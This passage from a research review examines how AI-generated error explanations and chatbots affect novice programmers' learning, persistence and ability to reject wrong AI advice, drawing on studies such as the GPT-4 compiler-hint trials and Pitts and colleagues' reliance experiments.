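Students' opinions partly reflected which messages helped them. In Santos and Becker's study, students liked the handwritten messages best, and those messages also helped them most. But students also rated GPT-4's explanations clearly above the compiler's messages, even though the explanations shortened repair time on only one task. A teacher who had seen only the ratings would have expected GPT-4 to help on far more tasks.

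Participants in the study by Moraru and colleagues rated the short rewrites as easier to understand, simpler in vocabulary and more respectful than Python's messages. They also thought the rewrites wasted less of their effort and did more to help them recognize the underlying problem. These ratings reflect what people liked. Even the last one doesn't show that the rewrites were more useful, because each participant had seen only one message and could not know how they would have done with another.

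In the Athene study, students wanted more AI help even though they were lukewarm about the help they had received. Their average agreement that AI had made the assignment easier was 2.87 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint. Only 7 of 33 thought the assignment had taken less time than usual. Fourteen believed they had learned more than usual, 16 saw no difference and 3 believed they had learned less. Kimmel and colleagues found that some students welcomed the comments simply because Athene normally gave them so little information.

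A student may appreciate a clear explanation and still lack the skill to act on it. In the Prolific experiment, skill made a larger difference than the style of the message. Among higher-skill participants, 80% repaired their program, compared with 47% of the lower-skill group.

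## Experiments on what students can do once the help is gone

Some researchers have used withdrawal tests, which measure what students can do once the help is gone, because students may repair programs faster without having learned to debug.

### Performance with help and learning

An experiment that takes the help away needs a comparison group that never had it, because students improve with practice whatever tools they use. If a class that used an AI system forgets fewer semicolons in December than in October, the improvement may have come from practice alone.

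Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what people can do while they practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later without support. Help can improve performance but reduce learning, since people often remember an answer better if they had to work it out. A student who fixes a programming error alone has to interpret the error message, find the faulty line and test a guess. An explanation that names the line and the cause removes much of the work students are meant to practice. But a student who is completely stuck isn't practicing anything useful, and an explanation might teach them a rule that they wouldn't learn from an hour of guessing.

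Work done with a chatbot is even harder to interpret, because current models can complete most first-year exercises by themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) makes a similar point about AI usage records, which show what people accomplish with AI but not whether they are becoming able to do it alone. High exam scores are also poor evidence of independent skill if students could use generative AI during the exam, yet at least three programming studies included in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) measured learning this way.

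In some of these experiments, students received explanations of their errors but wrote the programs themselves. In others, they had a general chatbot that would write the whole program on request. Students with the chatbot could skip the programming altogether, so if they did poorly after losing it, that does not show that explaining errors harms learning.

### GPT-4 hints for compiler errors

In *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, Pankiewicz and Baker (2024) tested how students performed after AI hints were taken away. The study ran in a first-semester C# course at a large Polish university in the winter of 2023–24. Students could practice on a website with more than 140 optional exercises in 14 modules. During the first half of each module, the experimental group received a hint from GPT-4 whenever their code failed to compile. The second half had harder exercises and no hints.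 The control group saw only the compiler's own messages throughout.

GPT-4 received the exercise text, the student's code and the results of the automatic checks. Each hint explained the error, suggested a way to fix it and reminded the student of the underlying rule. In the paper's example, the student has left out a semicolon. The hint explains the message "; expected", recommends adding a semicolon at the end of the line `int a = 2*b`, and notes that every C# statement must end with one. This is close to a full fix in words, since the student still has to type the change but doesn't have to find the mistake.

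The analysis covers 97 novices, defined as students who rated their programming knowledge at 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. Pre-test scores supported these ratings, with a median of 24% for the novices and 71% for their more experienced classmates. Only 61 of the novices submitted anything, and they made 14,830 submissions in total.

Pankiewicz and Baker calculated the share of students' first five submissions to each exercise that contained each of the six most common compiler errors. While the hints were available, the hint group made three of the errors more often than the control group and lost an early lead on a fourth. After the hints stopped, the hint group made five of the six errors less often than the control group.

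The exception was an error caused by trying to store a value in a variable of an incompatible type, such as a fractional number in a variable for whole numbers. Pankiewicz and Baker suggest that fixing it requires a deeper understanding of data types. Unlike a missing semicolon, which always has the same fix, a type error might need a different kind of variable, an explicit conversion or a change to the calculation. A student who remembers last week's fix may therefore still choose the wrong one.

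The result on the other five errors is encouraging but weak. The paper presents it in charts, without significance tests. If the hints had no lasting effect and each error were an independent coin toss, the hint group would still come out ahead on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Some errors were also rare. A missing closing parenthesis made up only 2% of the data, so a few students repeating that mistake could have shifted the result.

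The share of submissions with a given error is also an ambiguous measure. It falls if students write cleaner code or fix the error sooner, but also if they make many extra submissions that compile and print the wrong answer. The hint group's poor results while it had hints may partly reflect carelessness, since students who expect a pop-up to find their mistakes have less reason to check their code before submitting.

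Of the 25 students who rated the hints, 14 generally found them very or extremely useful, while five found them slightly useful or not useful at all. Students with hints also reported being focused more often after a compiler error and confused or frustrated less often, though these comparisons involved only 28 people.

### No lasting benefit across the whole class

In *Impact of LLM Feedback on Learner Persistence in Programming*, Zhou, Pankiewicz and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion from 257 students and 43,795 submissions. Again, GPT-4 explained compiler errors only in the first half of each module. The researchers randomly assigned students to the two groups and adjusted the comparisons for pre-test scores.

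The study examined persistence, which can be productive or futile. It defined futile persistence, or "wheel spinning," as making at least seven submissions to an exercise without solving it. The table shows how the hint group differed from the control group, in percentage points.

| Measure | Difference with hints available | Difference after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | +2.9 (significant) | +1.6 (not significant) |
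| Share of exercises solved | +2.8 (borderline) | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Share of exercises with wheel spinning | −2.5 (significant) | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Share of exercises with a break of two hours or more | −3.5 (borderline) | −1.2 (not significant) |

While they had hints, students were also significantly less likely to spend an unusually long time on an exercise. On the hardest exercises, hints raised the average final score by 5.9 points. Zhou and colleagues concluded that almost all of these benefits disappeared once students no longer had hints.

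For some measures, the data do not establish that the benefit was lost. The estimated advantage in exercises solved shrank from 2.8 points to 1.6 after the help was withdrawn, but the plausible range for the second figure, about −1.5 to +4.7, includes both no benefit and the full original benefit. The evidence for a lost benefit is stronger for wheel spinning, where the difference changed direction.

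The one significant difference that remained was on challenging exercises, where students who had previously received hints were less likely to take an unusually long time. But the researchers compared the groups on eight measures, first for all exercises and again for the challenging ones. With 16 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

### One deployment, two verdicts

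The two papers almost certainly analyze the same deployment. Both describe a mandatory first-semester C# course with 14 modules on the same topics, each with five to 14 exercises. Both used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, removed the hints halfway through each module, and print the same semicolon example. Pankiewicz and Baker started with 259 consenting students and Zhou and colleagues had 257, with 29% women in each group. Zhou and colleagues also cite the earlier paper for how often compiler errors occurred in their own trial.

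The two papers differ in small details. Pankiewicz and Baker give the number of exercises as 146 in one place and 143 in another, with hints on 71 of them, while Zhou and colleagues count 141, with hints on 72, and do not name the semester. Different rules for excluding data could explain the different counts. Unless there were two nearly identical deployments, the papers are two analyses of one experiment and should not be counted as one success and one failure.

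The choice of students may explain part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues included the whole class, and students who could already program had little to learn from a hint about a semicolon. A benefit for the 97 novices could disappear in the average over all 257 students.

The two studies also measured different things, so their results could both be right. A student who learns where semicolons go may still be unable to write a loop that sorts a list. After the hints stopped, this student would make fewer syntax errors, as Pankiewicz and Baker found, but would solve no more exercises, as Zhou and colleagues found. The simplest alternative is that the five-out-of-six result was luck, which a significance test might have revealed.

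Zhou and colleagues suggest that many students lacked the programming experience to absorb the feedback. That fits poorly with the earlier analysis, which found the apparent benefit among the least experienced students. They also suggest that compiler errors, which occurred in under 10% of submissions, were too rare for students to learn much from them. Yet Pankiewicz and Baker report 1,222 hints for 3,487 submissions by novices, about one for every three, so the novices had plenty of opportunities to learn from the hints.

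Someone with the data could settle much of this by testing the novices on Zhou and colleagues' measures and the whole class on the six errors. Even then, the experiment would cover only short withdrawals, because the hints returned at the start of the next module, usually a week later, and the students took no final debugging test without them. The students may also have used ChatGPT outside the website, which would have made the two groups more alike.

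Research on older hint software found a similarly narrow benefit. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an experiment by Marwan and colleagues in which novices recruited online wrote short programs by snapping blocks together. Code hints with explanations improved their work while the hints were available. The evidence of a later benefit came from participants whom the researchers had also asked to explain the hints to themselves. It was limited to skills they had already practiced, and the researchers had not planned the analysis that found it.

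The evidence suggests that explaining compiler errors does little harm to later performance. It may help beginners avoid simple syntax errors, but it has not been shown to make them better programmers.

### Chatbots that also write the program

The results look worse when students have a chatbot that can do the whole exercise. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computer science students three small C programs to complete in 30 minutes. Nearly all the students had a year or less of experience in C. Some could use ChatGPT, while the others could use Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the Google group scored 69%.

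The students then took a quiz on the exercises without access to their code, and took it again 48 hours later. It had ten open questions, some about general programming concepts and some about details of the programs they had submitted. The ChatGPT group scored 41% immediately and 39% two days later, while the Google group scored 53% and 52%. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they forgot over the 48 hours, so the ChatGPT group scored lower on the second quiz because they had learned less to begin with.

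This quiz is a limited test of skill. For one question, students had to recall a line of code from their own submission, and straight after the session 85% of the Google group and 48% of the ChatGPT group could do so accurately. Students who had pasted in a program would naturally struggle with that, but people can forget the code they submitted and still know how to write another program. Bergh and Vassar do not report results for the general concept questions separately, and students did not have to write or repair a new program without help.

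Of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it, which is much closer to asking for an explanation of an error. The paper does not compare the two groups' quiz scores. Another student, who was excluded from the results, had asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only questions or hints. The conversation became repetitive, and time ran out before the student finished the second exercise.

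*Efficiency or Understanding?* (Talandron-Felipe, 2025), a trial with a separate test of programming knowledge, supports the same conclusion. The participants were 30 second-year students at a rural state university in the Philippines. They had completed two programming courses, but their pre-test results showed fragmentary knowledge, and the study classed them as novices. Half could use ChatGPT for two hours while they wrote three programs, and the other half could not use AI. The ChatGPT group produced 39 fully correct programs out of a possible 45, and the other group produced 28.

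After a 15-minute break, everyone repeated the 20-question pre-test without help. The ChatGPT group's average rose from 9.20 to 10.87, while the average of the group without AI rose almost twice as much, from 9.40 to 12.40. The difference between the groups' final scores was statistically significant, but with 15 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from close to zero to about three questions.

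Screen recordings suggest why. Students with ChatGPT often pasted in the whole problem and, when the resulting program failed, asked for another version. Students without it wrote a few lines, tested them and added more. They had to debug their own mistakes, while the ChatGPT group left the writing and much of the debugging to ChatGPT. Using the same test twice may have made both groups' gains look larger, but it doesn't obviously favor either group. A test after 15 minutes can't show whether the advantage lasted until the next week.

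In *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked at whether the effect depends on proficiency. They recruited 12 beginners and 12 intermediate students, who watched a ten-minute video about an unfamiliar technique for searching lists and then had 30 minutes to apply it. Half of each group could use GPT-3.5, while the rest could use websites but no AI. The researchers ran 500 tests on each program, then asked the students to explain their solution and relate it to the video.

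Beginners with ChatGPT passed an average of 411 tests, compared with 81 for beginners without it. Intermediate students passed about 291 with or without it. But four of the six beginners with ChatGPT showed a weak understanding of their own solution, compared with one of the six without it. Among the intermediate students, four of the six without ChatGPT showed a strong understanding, while none of those with it did.

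On the question about the technique itself, Chen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT may have helped beginners, because one of the six who used it showed a strong understanding and none of the six without it did. This reading is generous, since three of the six beginners with ChatGPT showed a weak understanding, compared with one of the six without it. With groups this small, one student's answer can change the conclusion. The study also asked students to explain the work they had just finished instead of writing another program, so it does not fully test what they can do once the help is gone.

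In all of these trials, students with a chatbot submitted better programs than their later answers would suggest. Each study was small and used a different test, so the shared finding is more convincing than any single result. An earlier experiment is a reason for caution, since Bergh and Vassar report that beginners learning Python with generative AI wrote better code than a comparison group but did not differ significantly from it on tests taken immediately afterward and a week later.

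### Less time with the material

Students with a chatbot may learn less simply because they finish sooner. In Bergh and Vassar's study, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 16 minutes on the exercises and the Google group 24. On the hardest exercise, the Google group took almost twice as long, and three students with ChatGPT finished in less than a minute. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for time, because ChatGPT itself caused the difference. That is reasonable for estimating the tool's overall effect, but it leaves open whether the ChatGPT group would have learned as much as the Google group if they had spent the eight minutes they saved studying the code.

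An experiment outside programming suggests that students may retain what they learn with AI after they lose access to it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students with access to AI spent about as long as those without it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group that had had access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group's 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

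Most of the students who used AI in this experiment asked it to explain concepts, and only 9% used it mainly to write the essay for them. The advantage of that 9% had faded after a week. The experiment shows that students can learn more with a chatbot than without one in the same study time. But answering factual questions about gene editing is very different from finding a bug, so the result is not evidence that chatbots improve debugging.

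### Experienced developers and debugging questions

A trial from the AI company Anthropic tested debugging directly, but its participants were not beginners. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who had more than a year's experience with Python and used it at least once a week. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although 29 had been coding for seven years or more. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

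The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that included questions on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, but the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not significant, so spending less time on the tasks probably doesn't explain much of the gap in scores.

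The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, whereas both groups read a similar amount of code. The explanation is plausible, and it suggests caution about any tool that removes errors before a learner has dealt with them. But the comparison by question type was exploratory, not one the researchers had committed to in advance, and the paper shows the scores only in a chart.

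Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the developers in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
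| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Developers who asked the AI for explanations did about as well on the quiz as those who had no AI, and far better than those who delegated the work to it. The four who relied on the AI for debugging were the slowest and had the lowest scores. At first sight, this suggests that students who paste every error message into a chatbot may learn less.

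But the developers chose these approaches themselves. Someone who already understands a task can ask a good question about concepts. Someone who is lost may have little choice but to ask for repeated fixes, and would probably have done badly on the quiz with any kind of help. The groups were also tiny, and the developers asked for debugging help only nine times in total, compared with 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code. Anthropic therefore does not claim that the way people used the assistant caused the differences in their scores.

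The trial is still relevant to beginners, because everyone in it was learning something new. But the participants were experienced developers, who can read Python fluently and already know how to investigate a bug. Beginners are still learning those skills, so they could lose more by delegating. They could also gain more from an explanation, since they are more likely to be stuck without one. A study of professionals cannot show which effect is larger for beginners.

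In Shen and Tamkin's first preliminary study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers added stricter warnings, about 25% still did. They then switched to another recruitment platform, where screen recordings let them confirm that people had followed the rules. If participants secretly use AI after the official help ends, a withdrawal test doesn't measure what they can do on their own.

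### Giving up when the help disappears

Losing AI help may affect people's willingness to try as well as what they know. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that had been given the correct answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem and were not penalized for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

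In the first fractions experiment, the researchers excluded far more people from the control group than from the AI group, which may have made the difference between the groups look larger. The second fractions experiment corrected this with a pre-test. People who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They also skipped slightly more problems (10% compared with 7%), but that difference was not significant. In the reading experiment, the AI group solved 76% of the problems and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. Both differences were significant.

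All the help in these experiments was correct, so the harm came from depending on the chatbot, not from accepting wrong answers. The effect appeared after sessions of about 15 minutes, but the researchers tested people immediately afterward, so they don't know whether it lasted even until the next day.

Beginners often need several attempts to debug a program, so those who give up sooner leave more errors unfixed. Zhou and colleagues found no clear loss of persistence in the C# course after the compiler hints stopped. Students who had received hints made about as many submissions per exercise as the control group and were no more likely to take long breaks. This may be because the hints dealt only with compiler errors, so students still had to work out the logic of every program themselves.

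Liu and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with that explanation. Most people in the AI group reported using the chatbot mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who reported using it for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But participants, like Anthropic's developers, chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more determined from the start. To find out whether hints themselves make the difference, researchers have to assign the kind of help at random, as in trials that compare guarded tutors with open chatbots.

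## What novices do when the explanation is wrong

Liu and colleagues gave their participants a chatbot that had the correct answers, so accepting its help was always safe. A beginner who asks a language model about an error may get a wrong answer. Other researchers have given students a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and recorded which ones they accepted. Students accepted 86% of the wrong answers in one experiment and 8% in another.

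### Four outcomes and two rates

An AI answer can be right or wrong, and a student can accept or reject it:

| | Student accepts | Student rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Useful help | False rejection |
| **AI is wrong** | False acceptance | Error caught |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the person rejects. A student who sees ten wrong explanations and believes four of them has a false acceptance rate of 40%, regardless of how many correct explanations the student also saw.

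A student can avoid accepting any wrong explanations by rejecting every explanation, or avoid rejecting any correct ones by accepting every explanation, so neither error rate means much alone. Combining the two into one accuracy score can also mislead. If nine in ten explanations are correct, a student who accepts them all is right 90% of the time without exercising any judgment.

### An assistant that was wrong on six problems out of 14

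In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 short Python problems on loops, conditionals, data structures and basic algorithms. The students were taking computing-related courses and had all used Python before, so some were probably past the novice stage. A chatbot offered a recommendation on each problem. Eight recommendations were accurate, and six contained a deliberate mistake, such as an incorrect loop condition or a missing parenthesis.

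The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance so that everyone saw the same ones, and shuffled the order of the problems. Students could follow or ignore each recommendation and could ask follow-up questions, which GPT-3.5 answered. They received extra credit for taking part.

The 2025 paper focuses on which students accepted or rejected the advice. *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026), a larger study with nearly the same design, is the best source for average rates. In that study, 432 students at the University of Florida read short blocks of code and worked out what each would print. They followed 86.0% of the misleading recommendations and rejected only 2.4% of the correct ones. The average student caught fewer than one of the six errors.

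Overall, students made the right decision about the advice 61.8% of the time. Eight of the 14 recommendations were correct, so a student who accepted them all without reading the code would have been right 57.1% of the time. The students' own judgment added less than five percentage points to that.

Students gave the correct output on 61.2% of the problems, almost the same as their share of right decisions, so they must usually have found the correct answer in the few cases where they rejected a misleading recommendation. They had probably worked through the code themselves and noticed that the chatbot's answer didn't match.

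The 86% figure may somewhat overstate how often the chatbot misled people. The researchers counted a recommendation as accepted if the student's final answer agreed with it, and no group worked without the chatbot, so some students might have made the same mistake unaided. The students also had little to gain from checking, since a wrong answer didn't break a program they needed.

### Which students accepted wrong advice

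Students in the 2025 experiment filled in questionnaires before and after the task, and the table shows how their answers correlated with their behavior. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. "Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

| Questionnaire measure | Right decisions overall | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting correct advice |
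|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in programming (before) | 0.33 | Not significant | −0.31 |
| Programming knowledge (before) | 0.37 | Not significant | −0.44 |
| Need for cognition (before) | 0.37 | Not significant | −0.31 |
| Trust in the chatbot (after) | −0.30 | 0.44 | Not significant |
| Satisfaction with the chatbot (after) | −0.29 | 0.35 | Not significant |

Students who rated their programming knowledge and confidence highly made better decisions overall. Pitts and colleagues conclude that programming knowledge protects students against flawed advice. In the separate results for good and bad advice, however, the more knowledgeable students were less likely to reject good advice but not detectably better at spotting bad advice. No questionnaire given before the task predicted who would accept the wrong recommendations, including those on general trust in AI, worries about it and understanding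 of how it works.

Even the overall advantage disappeared in the larger study. Among its 432 students, programming knowledge, programming confidence and need for cognition were almost uncorrelated with right decisions (all correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04). One possible reason is that those students rejected so little correct advice that expertise could barely improve their decisions. Another is that the earlier result, from 50 people, was partly luck. Both studies also relied on students' ratings of their own knowledge, and a programming test might have given a different result.

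Students who trusted the chatbot more at the end had made worse decisions, and this result did appear in both experiments. In the larger experiment, each additional point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with a rate of right decisions about 3.7 percentage points lower, or half a problem out of 14. The researchers looked for a moderate level of trust at which students did best and found none.

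Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which accepting a recommendation makes a student more satisfied and trusting, and so less careful with the next one. This may happen, but the data fit a simpler account equally well. Students rated their trust after the task, so those who caught the chatbot's mistakes may have trusted it less because they caught them. Students' general trust before the task was not linked to catching mistakes, which slightly favors this account. Asking students how much they trusted the chatbot before each recommendation would help to distinguish the two.

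The same doubt applies to another finding from the larger study. Students who said they understood AI well, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, made somewhat better decisions than their peers, but only when their trust in the chatbot was low. Perhaps trust stops even reflective students from checking. Or perhaps reflective students who happened to miss the errors came to trust the chatbot like everyone else.

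Students were partly aware that they were relying too much on the model. In the 2025 experiment, students who said afterwards that they had accepted suggestions without understanding or checking them tended to have accepted more wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.36. Students in interviews also describe accepting answers they found unclear.

### Correct advice ignored or misapplied

In a field study at Johns Hopkins University, students taking quizzes were much less willing to follow a chatbot. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 315 conversations that 182 students had with ChatGPT-4 in the autumn of 2023. The quizzes covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health, so the results concern programming only indirectly. For 30 minutes of a weekly session, the chatbot replaced the fellow students who normally led the group.

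The researchers classified each conversation by whether ChatGPT's replies were factually correct, whether they addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed them, and whether the student's final answer was right. Their counts come out as follows:

| ChatGPT's replies | Followed, right answer | Followed, wrong answer | Not followed, right answer | Not followed, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
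| Correct and relevant (212) | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant (47) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong (56) | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

(A note in the paper gives 46 cases of students who followed a correct but irrelevant reply and got the wrong answer. The paper's own table has one such case, which is the number that makes the total come to 315.)

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not rely on ChatGPT too much. They point out that 46 conversations ended with a student ignoring good advice and getting the answer wrong, compared with 13 in which a student followed wrong advice to a wrong answer. But ChatGPT gave correct and relevant replies almost four times as often as wrong ones, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Although they were far more skeptical than the Florida students, they followed wrong advice in 30 of 56 conversations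 (54%). They did not follow correct, relevant advice in 81 of 212 (38%).

Both rates are rough. Ignoring correct advice isn't a mistake if the student already knows what to do, and in 35 of the 81 conversations the student solved the problem anyway. Oddly, students who followed wrong advice got the right answer more often (57%) than those who followed correct, relevant advice (50%). The labeling rules probably explain this, because a conversation counted as wrong if ChatGPT contradicted itself at any point. A student who ignored its first, mistaken answer and used the corrected one would have counted as following wrong advice. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and its agreement with human experts, just over 85%, was measured on at most a few dozen conversations.

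The 66 students' attempts in the "followed, wrong answer" cell of the top row were the largest single group in the study. In one example, a student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. The student divided by 20, apparently a temperature in degrees Celsius, when the formula needs the same temperature in kelvins, 293. (The paper's caption for this example says the student did not follow the advice, although the category is for students who did, which shows how hard "following" is to define.)

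The four outcomes don't cover cases where the student accepts correct help and still gets the problem wrong, so neither rate would count them. Similarly, in programming, a beginner might learn from the chatbot that a loop runs one time too many, agree, and then change the starting value when the fault is in the end condition.

### Judging code after a first course

To reject a faulty repair, a student has to see that the code doesn't do what it should. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners can do this. The participants were 32 Northeastern University students who had completed one introductory Python course and no other computing course.

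Each student worked on five problems. For each one, they read a description and predicted what a correct program should output for three inputs. They then read a program written by Code Llama, a language model for code, and predicted what that program would actually output for the same inputs. Half of the programs were wrong, and the researchers reminded students that the code might contain bugs.

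One program was supposed to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god" and "tac". The faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would return "dog" and "cat". Its comments described each step accurately, including the extra one.

Students predicted all three intended outputs correctly in 59% of cases, but all three actual outputs in only 32.5%. They did significantly worse when the program was wrong. In 55 of the 160 cases they understood the problem and still failed to predict what the code would do.

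Twenty-nine of the 32 students answered at least once with a program's intended output instead of its actual output. Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to favor what an automated system produces over other evidence. Only three students said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work as described.

Some of these answers may have been sensible guesses. Eighteen students came across Python features they didn't know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses text. If a student knows what a program is for but can't read one of its lines, the best guess is the intended output. This student hasn't judged the code to be correct, but is just as unable to reject it as a student who has.

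Half of the students also reported at least one program that seemed wrong but whose output they couldn't predict. Ten of these 16 could say exactly where the program departed from the description, while the other six knew only that something was wrong. One student noticed a mismatch and blamed the worked example in the instructions. Another had apparently never seen recursion, a normal technique in which a function calls itself, and so predicted that the program would fail on every input. A beginner who reasons this way will reject some good repairs.

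### Programmers who could test the answers

More experienced people also miss errors, even when they can run the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ChatGPT, asked 12 people to rate answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. Eleven were students, mostly graduate students, but only one of the 12 described themselves as a beginner. For each question, they saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from a human, without labels. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong.

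Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They could search the web and read documentation, and all of them ran code from at least one answer. They still failed to recognize 39% of the wrong answers. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough explanations had persuaded them, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to missing an error, though a study of 12 people could detect only a very strong relationship.

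The researchers checked 517 of ChatGPT's answers themselves and found incorrect information in 52% of them. ChatGPT was much less accurate at the time of the study, but the results are still useful evidence that people can miss errors even when they are looking for them with a code editor open.

### Two studies of STEM learners

Two studies of learners in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) got very different results.

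Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, examined how people in an open-ended online STEM learning environment handled a chatbot's factual errors. Most struggled to detect the errors, even though they could consult reading materials and the internet. Unnoticed errors harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability.

The study was quasi-experimental and did not rely entirely on random assignment, so differences between the learners may explain part of the harm.

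*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) tested whether students could spot hallucinations, which are confident but false outputs from a language model, in answers to physics questions. The 38 engineering students had all taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. They saw four multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and a short rationale from GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were right and two were wrong. Students said whether each answer was correct and how confident they were.

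These students accepted only six of the 76 wrong answers they saw between them, a false acceptance rate of 7.9%. They rejected 16 of the 76 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 21.1%. (One sentence in the results section says that students were worse at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones. The counts show the opposite, and the paper's discussion has it the right way round.)

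Students who used AI tools more often tended to make fewer correct judgments (a correlation of −0.36). Students were highly confident in several of the six false acceptances. But with only four questions per student and so few false acceptances, neither result is strong evidence of how frequent use affects judgment.

### When judging beats accepting everything

Deutsch and Oca's students were good at catching errors, but they also rejected a fifth of the correct answers. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right.

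Suppose the AI gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. A student who accepts all of them makes 60 correct decisions. A student with the rates in this study accepts 78.9% of the 60 right answers, or about 47, and rejects 92.1% of the 40 wrong ones, or about 37, for a total of 84. Judging each answer is clearly worthwhile. When the AI improves, the balance changes:

| Right answers out of 100 | Correct decisions if the student accepts all | Correct decisions if the student judges each one |
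|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 84 |
| 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 95 | 95 | 80 |

With 95 right answers, judging catches nearly all of the five errors but throws away about 20 good answers. In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are right, judging makes more correct decisions when

(1 − *p*) × (1 − false acceptance rate) > *p* × false rejection rate.

The left side is the share of answers that are wrong and that the student catches, and the right side is the share that are right but that the student rejects. With rates of 7.9% and 21.1%, the sides are equal when *p* is about 0.81. Judging each answer therefore beats accepting them all only if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time.

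GPT-5.1 fell below that line in the tests from which Deutsch and Oca drew their examples. Given screenshots of the questions, it was right in 76% of trials on mechanics and 57% on electricity and magnetism. In the Python course that Heickal and Lan studied, one model's hints were above the line and its test cases were below it. The language model that rated the hints marked only 2% as incorrect, so accepting every hint would beat judging at these rates. But 24% of the test cases apparently gave the wrong expected output, so at most 76% were right, and students would do better to judge those. Advice to "always check the AI" or to "trust it" doesn't account for such differences between kinds of help.

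The 81% figure is uncertain. Twelve of the 16 false rejections came from one question about electricity and magnetism. The break-even point would be 90% on the two mechanics questions alone and 74% on the other two. The calculation also holds only if people judge equally well however often the AI is wrong. A student who has read 50 correct explanations in a row probably reads the next one less carefully than a volunteer whose only job is to assess four answers.

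### What mistakes cost and what running the code changes

The calculation counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but they rarely are. A student who rejects a correct explanation may lose ten minutes, ask again or go to a teacher. A student who accepts a wrong one may carry a false idea about loops into next week's assignment, or waste an evening changing code that was fine. If a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a false rejection, judging explanations is worthwhile unless the AI is right more than about 95% of the time. But judging takes effort even when the explanation is right, and for a student who is about to give up, rejecting the one explanation that would have helped could be the worse mistake.

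Programming students can also test an answer before deciding whether to believe it, whereas a physics student who reads a wrong solution has to find the flaw by thinking. If a chatbot tells a programmer to add a colon to line 6, the programmer can add it and run the program. If the same error message appears, the programmer has lost perhaps 20 seconds by accepting the wrong advice. Testing also helps when the advice is right, since a skeptical student can try a suggestion they would otherwise have dismissed.

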